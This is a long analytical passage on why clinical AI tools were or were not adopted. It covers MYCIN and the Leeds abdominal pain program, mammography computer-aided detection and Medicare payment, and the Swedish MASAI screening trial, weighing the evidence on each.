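The interviews also show why clinicians may not use a tool their hospital has bought. In ten earlier papers on organisations' adoption decisions that Yu and Talwalkar surveyed, the recurring factors included data quality, regulation, and savings of time or money. But the clinician who has to sign the report worries about being wrong in front of a patient or a court, and may leave the tool switched off. An institution's decision can also persuade staff who have seen no new evidence about the tool. One interviewee had seen clinicians become more receptive to AI after their institution launched a secure language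 model for the whole hospital.

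## MYCIN and the Leeds abdominal pain program: good test results, little use

An institution's backing can make staff more willing to try a tool, but good test results do not always persuade institutions to give it. In the 1970s, two computer programs matched or beat hospital specialists at a difficult medical decision, yet neither came into wide use. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. The Leeds abdominal pain program, developed in England by the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues, estimated the cause of sudden abdominal pain in patients arriving at hospital. Both were early examples of *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, diagnoses or recommendations.

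### How MYCIN chose an antibiotic

A doctor treating a severe infection often has to pick a drug a day or two before the laboratory can identify the organism. MYCIN made this choice with about 500 if-then rules, which its developers drew largely from the experience of infectious disease specialists. van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives Rule 36 as an example. In plain English, it runs roughly as follows:

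- If the organism is Gram-negative (a result from a standard dye test),
- and it is shaped like a rod,
- and it grows without oxygen,
- then it is probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6.

The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that expresses an expert's judgement. Suppose the first two facts are certain but the third has a certainty of only 0.8. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6 to get 0.48. If a second rule supports the same organism at 0.4, it closes 40% of the remaining gap to certainty:

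0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.69

The program worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule for determining its identity, then prompted the doctor for any facts it could not work out from other rules. The doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question. In one sample consultation, MYCIN listed four bacteria that might be causing a 55-year-old man's blood infection and recommended gentamicin, which covers all four.

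### Ten cases of meningitis

MYCIN's developers first tested it on blood infections, but the results were hard to interpret because the study was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore hid the program's identity. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

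Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Stanford faculty (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
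| Junior specialist | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The five faculty members' scores ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. MYCIN came first, but its lead over the best of them was only two ratings out of 80. The significance test Yu and colleagues reported compared all ten prescribers at once, including the student, so it does not establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty. MYCIN was probably about as good as they were, which was still remarkable for a program in 1979.

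MYCIN missed no treatable organisms in ten cases, but a sample that small rules out only miss rates above 26%. The doctors who had treated the patients also missed none, but they did so by giving more drugs. In six of the ten cases, they prescribed two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

Yu and colleagues called for further studies in a clinical setting, but the developers had stopped work on MYCIN by the time the paper came out. From late 1978, they kept it running only for demonstrations and student projects.

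### Bayes' rule in Leeds

De Dombal chose abdominal pain because it is common and usually has one of a few causes. The Leeds program distinguished among seven diagnoses using counts from patients' records, whereas MYCIN used experts' judgements. When the Leeds team tried replacing the counts with clinicians' estimates, the program became much less accurate.

The program applied Bayes' rule, which combines how common each condition is with how often people who have it show each finding:

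P(condition | findings) ∝ P(condition) × P(finding 1 | condition) × P(finding 2 | condition) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the first Leeds trial, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had non-specific pain, which mostly means that doctors found no cause. Suppose that 75% of patients with appendicitis have pain low on the right side, and that 70% wince when a doctor presses there and lets go. Suppose the rates are 30% and 20% for non-specific pain. (These four rates are invented.) For a patient with both findings:

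- Appendicitis: 0.28 × 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.147
- Non-specific pain: 0.49 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0294

The first number is five times the second, so the patient has an 83% chance of appendicitis if we ignore the rarer conditions. This multiplication assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same condition. That is rarely quite true, but later researchers found that accounting for the dependence did not significantly improve accuracy.

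For 11 months in 1971, de Dombal's team ran the program alongside the surgeons at Leeds General Infirmary without showing them its answers. The program diagnosed 279 of 304 patients correctly (91.8%). The most senior doctor who saw each patient was right in 242 cases (79.6%). The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and following its diagnoses would have led to six unnecessary operations, while the surgeons performed more than twenty.

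Microsoft later tested MAI-DxO, also on 304 cases. The Leeds test was stronger in one way, because the team tried to include every patient who came onto the ward with abdominal pain. But it did not show what would happen when doctors saw the program's answers.

### Eight hospitals, before and after

The larger trial did show that. Adams, Chan and colleagues put the program on small desktop computers in eight British hospitals and compared 4,075 patients from before the installation with 12,662 from afterwards (*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, 1986).

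| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Operations that found nothing needing surgery, per year | 313 | 174 |
| Appendices already perforated at surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Bad management errors, such as delaying necessary surgery by 24 hours | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All of these are improvements, and several are the kind of safety evidence most buyers would want, from real patients in ordinary hospitals. The evidence for the fall in deaths is the weakest, with a p-value of 0.34. A difference at least this large would turn up about a third of the time even if nothing had really changed.

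A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the program's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. Junior doctors might have had better supervision in the later years, or taken more care because they knew researchers were checking their work. Adams and colleagues argued that randomising patients would have been very difficult, that it would have made doctors use the system unnaturally, and that the trial was an attempt to change doctors more than to treat patients. They could still have randomised the order in which hospitals got the computers.

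The computer was also only one part of a package. Doctors filled in a structured form that prompted them for the relevant symptoms, and some received regular feedback on their performance. Researchers divided 112 doctors in four of the hospitals into groups that used different parts of the package. Forms alone raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 45.7% to 56.7%, and forms with the computer raised it to 64.8%, so more than half of the 19-point gain came with the forms alone. Doctors who had the form, the computer and feedback reached at least 68% in every hospital.

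Part of the overall gain came from doctors committing to a diagnosis more often. A missing diagnosis counted as an error, and the share of patients with no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. But the share of firm, wrong diagnoses also fell.

The program was less accurate than it had been in 1971. Its top answer matched the final diagnosis in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and researchers knew the outcome. Doctors hadn't run some cases they thought obvious through the program, and including those raised the figure to just over 70%. The program's accuracy depended on the quality of the doctor's examination, and the earlier trial had used findings from more experienced doctors.

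### Five minutes a patient

Adams and colleagues recommended wider use across the National Health Service (NHS). Other British hospitals reproduced the results, as did many of those in a European project that covered 19 countries. Yet Hasman (1999), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, reported that doctors never used the program on a large scale, mainly because of the time it took. The desktop version needed five minutes per patient. A doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day would spend 75 to 100 minutes on it if they all had abdominal pain.

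Money is a less convincing explanation. The computer cost £2,500, plus £500 a year for maintenance, and some hospitals also paid a part-time assistant about £3,000 a year. Eight hospitals with an assistant each would have spent £76,000 over the two years, compared with the trial's estimate of £210,000 in direct savings. The researchers estimated national savings of over £20 million a year, but much of that was the value of beds that patients no longer occupied. A hospital saves that money only if it closes the beds or uses them for someone else.

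The assistants may have mattered more than one would guess from their salaries. The trial produced computer advice in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers encouraged it, but doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5%, and assistants ran it in nearly all the rest. A hospital that bought the computer without hiring an assistant could not have counted on the same level of use. In a survey after the trial, 94% of the doctors who replied wanted the system to be more widely available, and 30% said it took too much time when they were busy.

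MYCIN was slower still, and phoning a specialist was easier than using it. Two of its developers, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, published a book about the project in 1984. One chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, explains that a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The final chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, gives the usual number of questions as 50 or 60 and says that few doctors "want to type anything."

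The developers had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards and believed they could have done so with little extra work. They decided against it and never offered the program to a hospital, partly because they expected doctors to reject it for these practical reasons. Also, two of the project's medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for the medical side was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in designing a better system.

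MYCIN's developers started with what they called the "better mousetrap" theory, that the world would adopt any program that performed well on an important problem. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls their early view of adoption "naive" and concludes: "Acceptability is different from high performance."

### A program that replaced a form

The Stanford group's next program, ONCOCIN, partly tested this explanation. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and its developers designed it around the clinic's routine. Doctors already filled in a paper chart at each visit, so the developers replaced it with a similar chart on the screen. Doctors spent five to seven minutes at the terminal per visit, and the program then printed their progress notes. They needed about 30 minutes of training. Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of the program in May 1981.

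ONCOCIN supports the view that doctors will use a program that takes over a task they already have, but it is only loosely comparable to MYCIN. It covered a different branch of medicine, where doctors already followed detailed written protocols, and cancer specialists at Stanford had helped to design it.

Another early system, HELP, at the Latter-day Saints hospital in Utah, drew its data from the hospital's information system, so staff did not have to retype everything. Hasman concluded that decision support would reach large-scale use only as part of a system that already stores patient data. This happened later, when vendors of patient record systems began supplying prediction models.

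Integration would not have solved every problem, because many doctors did not think they needed help and so had little reason to spend even a minute checking their diagnoses. Hasman describes a study of junior doctors in an emergency department who were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses and treatment plans, although fewer than 60% of their diagnoses were correct.

Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, argues that the early programs addressed the wrong question. When doctors in one study could search the medical literature online, 6% of their queries were about diagnosis and 41% about treatment. Wyatt also cites a review in which decision support improved clinical practice in 33 of 45 trials on treatment or prevention, but in only one of five on diagnosis. The criticism fits the Leeds program better than MYCIN, which recommended drugs as well as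 identifying organisms.

### The same symptoms in another hospital

The Leeds program also depended on local figures. Suppose that at another hospital only 10% of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis and 70% have non-specific pain. The two findings from the earlier example would then mean a 56% chance of appendicitis, but a program still using the Leeds figures would report 83%. Hospitals do differ this way because local referral habits affect which patients arrive. Hasman adds that doctors in different places understood the same medical terms differently, which could make the program dangerous without extra training.

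Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

This result can be reconciled with the eight-hospital trial because the two studies made different comparisons. Sutton compared the program with doctors, while Adams and colleagues compared doctors before and after they had the program. A program slightly less accurate than a doctor can still help if it makes the doctor look again at a doubtful case. Also, two-fifths of the patients in the 1986 trial came from hospitals in Leeds, the setting that best suited the program, although the other hospitals improved too.

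Poor transfer gave hospitals a good reason to hesitate after 1989, but it explains less well why they hesitated during the previous 17 years, when most of the published evidence was favourable.

### Whether safety was a reason

People sometimes blame the failure of early medical AI on fear of lawsuits or professional pride, and *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions both. A doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding why may be legally negligent, and professionals tend to believe they are right until somebody gives them a reason to doubt it. The developers treated these as reasons for MYCIN to explain its advice. Liability could in principle also encourage doctors to use a program, since ignoring an available tool that reduces risk might itself be negligent.

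*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a 1980 survey of 146 physicians. They rated statements about computer consultation systems on a scale scored from −2 to 2.

- The most important requirement was that a system could explain its advice, at 1.42.
- Respondents did not insist that it never make a wrong diagnosis (−0.45) or an error in treatment (−0.25).
- They thought serious legal and ethical problems slightly unlikely (0.32 on a scale where positive numbers mean unlikely).
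- They thought it least likely of all that the systems would waste their time (1.05).

The last answer conflicts with what happened in Leeds, and opinions about an imaginary system may be a poor guide to whether doctors would use a real one. The sample was also probably favorable to computers, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing. Surgeons, the most important users for the Leeds program, approved of fewer uses of computers in medicine than other doctors did.

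Professional resistance probably contributed to the low use. *Why doctors don't use computers* found that practising physicians worried more than students and residents about how computers would affect their professional role, and that attitudes affected how much physicians used a hospital information system. In the eight-hospital trial, however, only four of the 76 doctors who answered the survey objected to the program on principle, and the few who were hostile ignored it.

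Neither program's developers recorded a hospital refusing it because of evidence that it harmed patients. Some safety problems became known after the decisions. In 1983 the computer scientist John McCarthy reported that MYCIN had accepted his entry that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient. New antibiotics had also made much of MYCIN's information out of date within five years, so a hospital that had installed the 1978 version and not updated it would have been giving patients outdated advice. Hasman's warning about danger in other hospitals dates from 1999.

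Most of this history comes from the people who built the programs. They may have found it easier to blame slow terminals than doctors' doubts about the programs' advice. Doctors who distrusted a program could leave it switched off without saying why.

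## Computer-aided detection in mammography: use followed payment

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The Leeds program took up doctors' time and brought a hospital no extra income, whereas CAD was quick to use and American clinics could soon charge for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system in 1998. Three years later, radiologists were using CAD on fewer than one in twenty screening mammograms of older women. Then Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over, began to pay for it, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on three in four. Most of the large studies of its effect on patients came later, and they found little or no benefit.

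### A second look at the film

Only about five in every 1,000 women screened are diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, so a radiologist reads hundreds of normal images for each one that shows cancer. Radiologists overlook some cancers that are visible on the film.

The first system, R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000, was meant to catch these. It scanned the film with a laser and searched the digital copy for possible signs of cancer. The radiologist read the original film as usual, then switched on the software, viewed the marked areas on a monitor, and checked them again on the film. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the marks were for use only after the initial reading. In principle, they could add to the radiologist's findings without replacing any of them.

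FDA (1998) announced that the software raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The agency relied on the manufacturer's clinical studies of more than 40,000 mammograms and on its own advisory panel, which endorsed the device unanimously (*R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet).

Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues published the main results in 2000. They collected 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were later found at screening. Panels of radiologists, who did not know which women had cancer, judged that 115 of these mammograms should have led to a recall, where the clinic asks the woman back for more tests. The software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%.

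Those 89 marks were only opportunities for detection, because nobody had observed a radiologist look at one and decide to act on it. FDA's figure of 88 appears to be a similar projection. The agency estimated that radiologists miss 20 cancers for every 80 they find, and that they simply overlook half of those 20. Adding 77% of the ten overlooked cancers to the original 80 gives 87.7.

The manufacturer had some evidence from clinics. Fourteen radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before they got the software and 7.6% afterwards, so the software did not seem to cause more false alarms. But there was no comparable measurement of whether they found more cancers.

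Later systems reached the market on similar evidence. In January 2002 the FDA approved a system from iCAD. According to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, the system's main studies projected at least 26% fewer missed cancers, based on 377 cases, with a small rise in further tests, from 16.6% to 17.2%.

### Congress adds a fee

Few CAD machines sold on approval alone. Installing one could cost more than $100,000, according to MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010), and a clinic could not bill Medicare for using it. In 2000 Congress required Medicare to cover CAD, and payments began the following year.

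| Year | Medicare screening mammograms read with CAD |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% |
| 2003 | 26.9% |
| 2004 | 39% |
| 2008 | 74% |

The first two figures come from *Diffusion of Computer-Aided Mammography After Mandated Medicare Coverage* (2010), by Joshua Fenton, a family physician at the University of California, Davis, and colleagues. The study sampled women aged 68 to 89. The later figures come from national billing records in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), so the difference between 2003 and 2004 may partly reflect the change of source. Sales followed a similar path. R2 had shipped just over 400 film systems when the FDA cleared its software for a digital mammography machine, and it passed 1,000 in September 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 gets FDA okay for ImageChecker DM* (2003).

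Fenton and colleagues also considered why Congress acted. Health Imaging's *AIM* reported that manufacturers regarded Medicare coverage as critical to early sales and lobbied for it. Women named breast cancer as a top health worry, and members of Congress may not have wanted to seem to deny them a new test. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no advisory body of its own to examine the medical evidence. These are the researchers' interpretations and don't show what any particular member was thinking.

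Coverage doesn't guarantee use. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) pointed out that payment also has to be high enough for providers to recover their costs. Payment for CAD was high enough. Medicare paid $19.13 per mammogram in 2003, so about 5,200 mammograms would cover a $100,000 installation. A clinic that screened 20 Medicare patients a day would reach that number in roughly a year, and sooner with fees from private insurers. After that, most of the fee was income.

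### Whether the fee caused the purchases

The timing suggests that payment increased the use of CAD, but other things changed in the same years. Clinics were moving from film to digital mammography, which made CAD easier to add because they no longer had to scan films. Radiologists also had some encouraging results from practice. In 2001 Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported on 12,860 women screened at their own community breast centre. They read each mammogram first without the software and then with it, and the second reading raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49.

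People in the field disagreed about how much payment drove CAD adoption. "I don't find it surprising that reimbursement drives behavior," Jim Culley, marketing director of the CAD manufacturer Hologic, told Nafziger (2010) in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*. He also maintained that more than 40 peer-reviewed studies supported the technology. Carol Lee, who chaired the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission and was not using CAD at the time, compared it to a spell-checker and could not imagine a practice adopting it solely to make extra money. Fenton accepted that the fee was meant to pay radiologists for the effort of looking twice.

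These views are compatible, because a radiologist can believe that CAD helps and still be unable to persuade a practice manager to spend $100,000 on it until somebody pays. Use was somewhat higher in private offices (81% in 2008) than in hospitals (70%), which fits a financial motive but could also reflect differences in equipment.

England's screening programme had no CAD fee. Two radiologists read each mammogram, so a computer that could replace one of them would have saved money. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues tested such a replacement in a trial of about 31,000 women, published in 2008. One radiologist with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two radiologists without it found 87.7%, but reading with CAD led to slightly more recalls. This was better evidence than American clinics had when they started buying CAD, yet the English programme kept its two readers. A Swedish-led team later reviewed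 53 articles on the same question in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, excluded 49 of them, and judged the remaining evidence insufficient.

Tomosynthesis, a later, three-dimensional form of mammography, also spread faster where payment was guaranteed. Richman, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Insurance Coverage Mandates and the Adoption of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, studied 9.6 million screening mammograms and found that clinics used tomosynthesis more in states that required insurers to cover it. Patients' own payments did not fall, so the mandates probably worked by changing what clinics offered. The combined evidence makes it likely that the Medicare fee was a major cause of CAD's spread, though nobody can say how many clinics would have bought CAD without the fee.

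### More recalls, about as many cancers

By 2004 there was already reason to doubt that CAD helped radiologists find more cancers. David Gur and colleagues compared about 115,000 mammograms from before and after a large practice in Pittsburgh introduced CAD. Radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 women without it and 3.55 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That summer the Radiological Society of North America issued a press release headed *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004). It described a retrospective study in which the software marked 71% of cancers that two readers had missed.

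In 2007 Fenton and colleagues published a larger study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They followed 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states from 1998 to 2002 and used cancer registries to find out who was diagnosed within a year of screening. Seven clinics installed ImageChecker during the study.

| At the seven clinics | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
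| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in recalls and biopsies was too large to attribute to chance, but the rise in sensitivity could have been chance because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Across all 43 clinics, accuracy was lower with CAD (AUC 0.871) than without it (0.919), after adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and clinics. The researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer found.

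The extra cancer might also be one that would never have caused harm. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive and others stay harmless, but doctors can't reliably tell which will, so they treat most of them. DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers found at the seven clinics. CAD is particularly good at spotting specks of calcium, often the only visible sign of DCIS.

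Other researchers' pooled results were more favorable to CAD. In an editorial described by Health Imaging, the physician Karla Kerlikowske calculated from them that using CAD on 100,000 women would find 50 more cancers but also cause 1,190 false alarms and 80 biopsies of healthy women. That is 24 false alarms per extra cancer, far fewer than Fenton's 157. Kerlikowske gave these numbers as a warning against adopting technology too readily, while Nafziger reported the same numbers as support for CAD. Whether finding one more cancer justifies 24 false alarms depends on how dangerous that cancer is, which the calculation leaves out.

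A later study of similar size, *Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection* (Fenton and colleagues, 2013), covered 409,459 mammograms of Medicare patients from 2001 to 2006. With CAD, the odds of a DCIS diagnosis were 17% higher, invasive cancer was equally common, and healthy women had 10% higher odds of a biopsy. The study was more favourable to CAD than the earlier one in one respect, because when a woman did have invasive cancer, the odds that it was at an early stage were 27% higher with CAD.

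Screening is meant to find cancers earlier, so this finding counts in CAD's favour. But CAD may not explain it, because clinics that bought CAD early may also have had newer scanners or patients who came more regularly. The study followed women for only a year after each mammogram and could not show whether CAD reduced deaths.

### Better images and more practice

Defenders of CAD reasonably replied that the clinics in the 2007 results had used early software on film, and for only 18 months on average. They argued that radiologists needed time to learn which marks to ignore, and that the software might work better on digital images. Leaving out each clinic's first three months with CAD had not changed Fenton's results, but three months may not have been long enough for radiologists to adjust.

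Constance Lehman and colleagues tested the reply in a 2015 study that used only digital mammograms. The study covered 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

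Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. The increase in false alarms reported in 2007 had disappeared, so radiologists may well have learned to ignore CAD's false marks, but they still weren't finding more cancers with it.

Better radiologists might have worked at clinics without CAD, so Lehman and colleagues looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53, so their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD.

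The 95% confidence interval for that number runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so the true effect could be very small. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's average rate, those would include about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed perhaps 24. A few more misses would have changed the result considerably. Lehman and colleagues also advised caution because the result came from a subgroup analysis.

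The main comparison has weaknesses too. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news service, noted that the researchers did not record which CAD software each clinic used and that the two groups of women differed. White women accounted for 83% of the mammograms read with CAD, compared with 49% of those read without it. Radiologists may also have used CAD for harder cases, which would make it look worse than it was. The study is still strong evidence against a large benefit. If CAD had found 20% more cancers, as its supporters hoped, the difference should have appeared in half a million mammograms.

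### Why the test sets misled

A typical test set contains a much higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of which were cancers that earlier screening had missed. With CAD, they caught 42.1% of these cancers, up from 32.2%, and recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%. Across all readings, CAD added 58 cancer detections and 118 false alarms, or about two false alarms per extra detection.

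If the same changes in percentages occurred among 1,000 ordinary women, five of whom have cancer, the radiologist would on average find 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women, or roughly 140 false alarms per extra cancer. The real figure would differ because missed cancers are harder to see than most, but most of the gap between two false alarms and 140 comes from how rare cancer is.

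The software's own marks had the same problem, appearing on 82% of the cancer-free cases in that test. Lehman and colleagues estimated that in practice, even on the most optimistic view, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer. A radiologist who has dismissed a thousand marks in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too, even when it is correct.

The rise in sensitivity in the 19-radiologist test may not show that the readers became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. All 19 recalled more healthy cases with CAD. A radiologist who simply became more cautious would also catch more cancers and raise more false alarms. In a test, these false alarms harm no one, because no healthy woman has to come back for a needle biopsy.

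Freer and Ulissey read real screening mammograms, which avoided the artificial mix of cases, but a radiologist who knows that the computer will check the film next may read it less carefully the first time. If so, the same radiologist working alone might have found some of the eight extra cancers credited to CAD.

Relying on the software can also cause misses. In 2006, Stephen Taplin and colleagues compared readings of cancers that CAD had marked with readings of those it had not. Radiologists did about equally well on the marked cancers with and without the software, at 83.1% and 82.7%, according to Patient Care Online. Of the cancers CAD had not marked, they found 37.4% unaided but only 30.1% with CAD, apparently because they took the missing mark as reassurance.

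FDA's instructions were supposed to prevent this by having radiologists finish reading the film before they saw the software's marks, so that a missing mark could not put them off. In a busy clinic, nobody checks that they follow that order. The retrospective studies could not have detected the problem, because they counted the cancers the software marked and had no way to count those a radiologist would stop looking for.

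### The fee ends and the software stays

CAD followed the first five of McKinlay's stages only loosely, because the large American studies were observational and no randomised trial settled the question in US practice. Use kept rising as the results were published. Medicare use reached 74% the year after Fenton's 2007 paper, and by 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in Lehman's research network were digital and read with CAD.

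In an editorial accompanying Lehman's study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD (Imaging Technology News, 2015). Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year nationally. By then Medicare paid only about $7 per mammogram for CAD, while many private insurers paid over $20.

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017 and included it in a single payment for the mammogram, so a clinic now earns the same whether or not it uses CAD. The new evidence may have contributed to the change, but billing authorities often combine services that doctors nearly always bill together, and by then this was true of CAD and mammography.

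Clinics kept using CAD after the fee shrank and then ended. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, a 2021 article, reported that US radiologists still read most screening mammograms with CAD. This is the main limit on the payment explanation, since the fee helps to explain why clinics bought CAD but not why they kept it. They had already paid for the equipment, and manufacturers were including CAD with new workstations. Fear of lawsuits may also have played a part, because a radiologist who misses a cancer with the software off is likely to be questioned about it by a lawyer.

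Medicare could have paid for CAD differently. Cary Gross, a Yale physician who studied the cost of screening, favoured coverage with evidence development, AuntMinnie reported. Under this scheme, Medicare pays for a promising technology only if someone collects data on how patients fare. A 2008 law also lets Medicare officials decide for themselves whether to add preventive tests, and they rejected virtual colonoscopy, a bowel scan, after reviewing the evidence. But Congress can still order coverage directly, as it did with CAD.

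The FDA moved computer-aided detection software into a lower risk category in February 2020. Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* sets out the rules for that category, which require tests showing that the device improves readers' performance. This is a stricter requirement than counting marked cancers, but a manufacturer can still meet it with a test set.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

Modern screening AI learns from large collections of mammograms and is much more accurate than the CAD of the 1990s, but its early evidence was of the same kind as CAD's. In one reader study described in *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, a commercial system raised radiologists' AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and their sensitivity from 83% to 86%.

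Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the usual European practice. In the other group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also see the areas that the AI marked as suspicious.

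The first report, on 80,033 women, was a safety check. Radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those in the control group found 5.1, so screening with AI was at least not missing more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the later results for all the women.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
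| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. Almost all of that reduction comes from dropping the second reader, so an American clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram could not expect a similar one.

Interval cancers are those that appear after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used them as its main outcome because they include cancers that a reader missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval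 from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI therefore narrowly met the standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is partly due to how it is defined, as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught one screening round early, and others may never have caused harm. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took the more hopeful view because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast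 cancer, so it is not yet known whether that view is right.

MASAI tested one product in one country, and the product has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. A clinic buying the software today is probably getting a version that is at least as good as the one MASAI tested but has not been through the trial itself.

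### Buying before the results

Gommers and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". By then, some health services had been using it for more than four years. Denmark's Copenhagen region brought AI into its screening programme in November 2021, seven months after the MASAI trial enrolled its first patient. In Germany, 12 screening sites used another AI system from July 2021.

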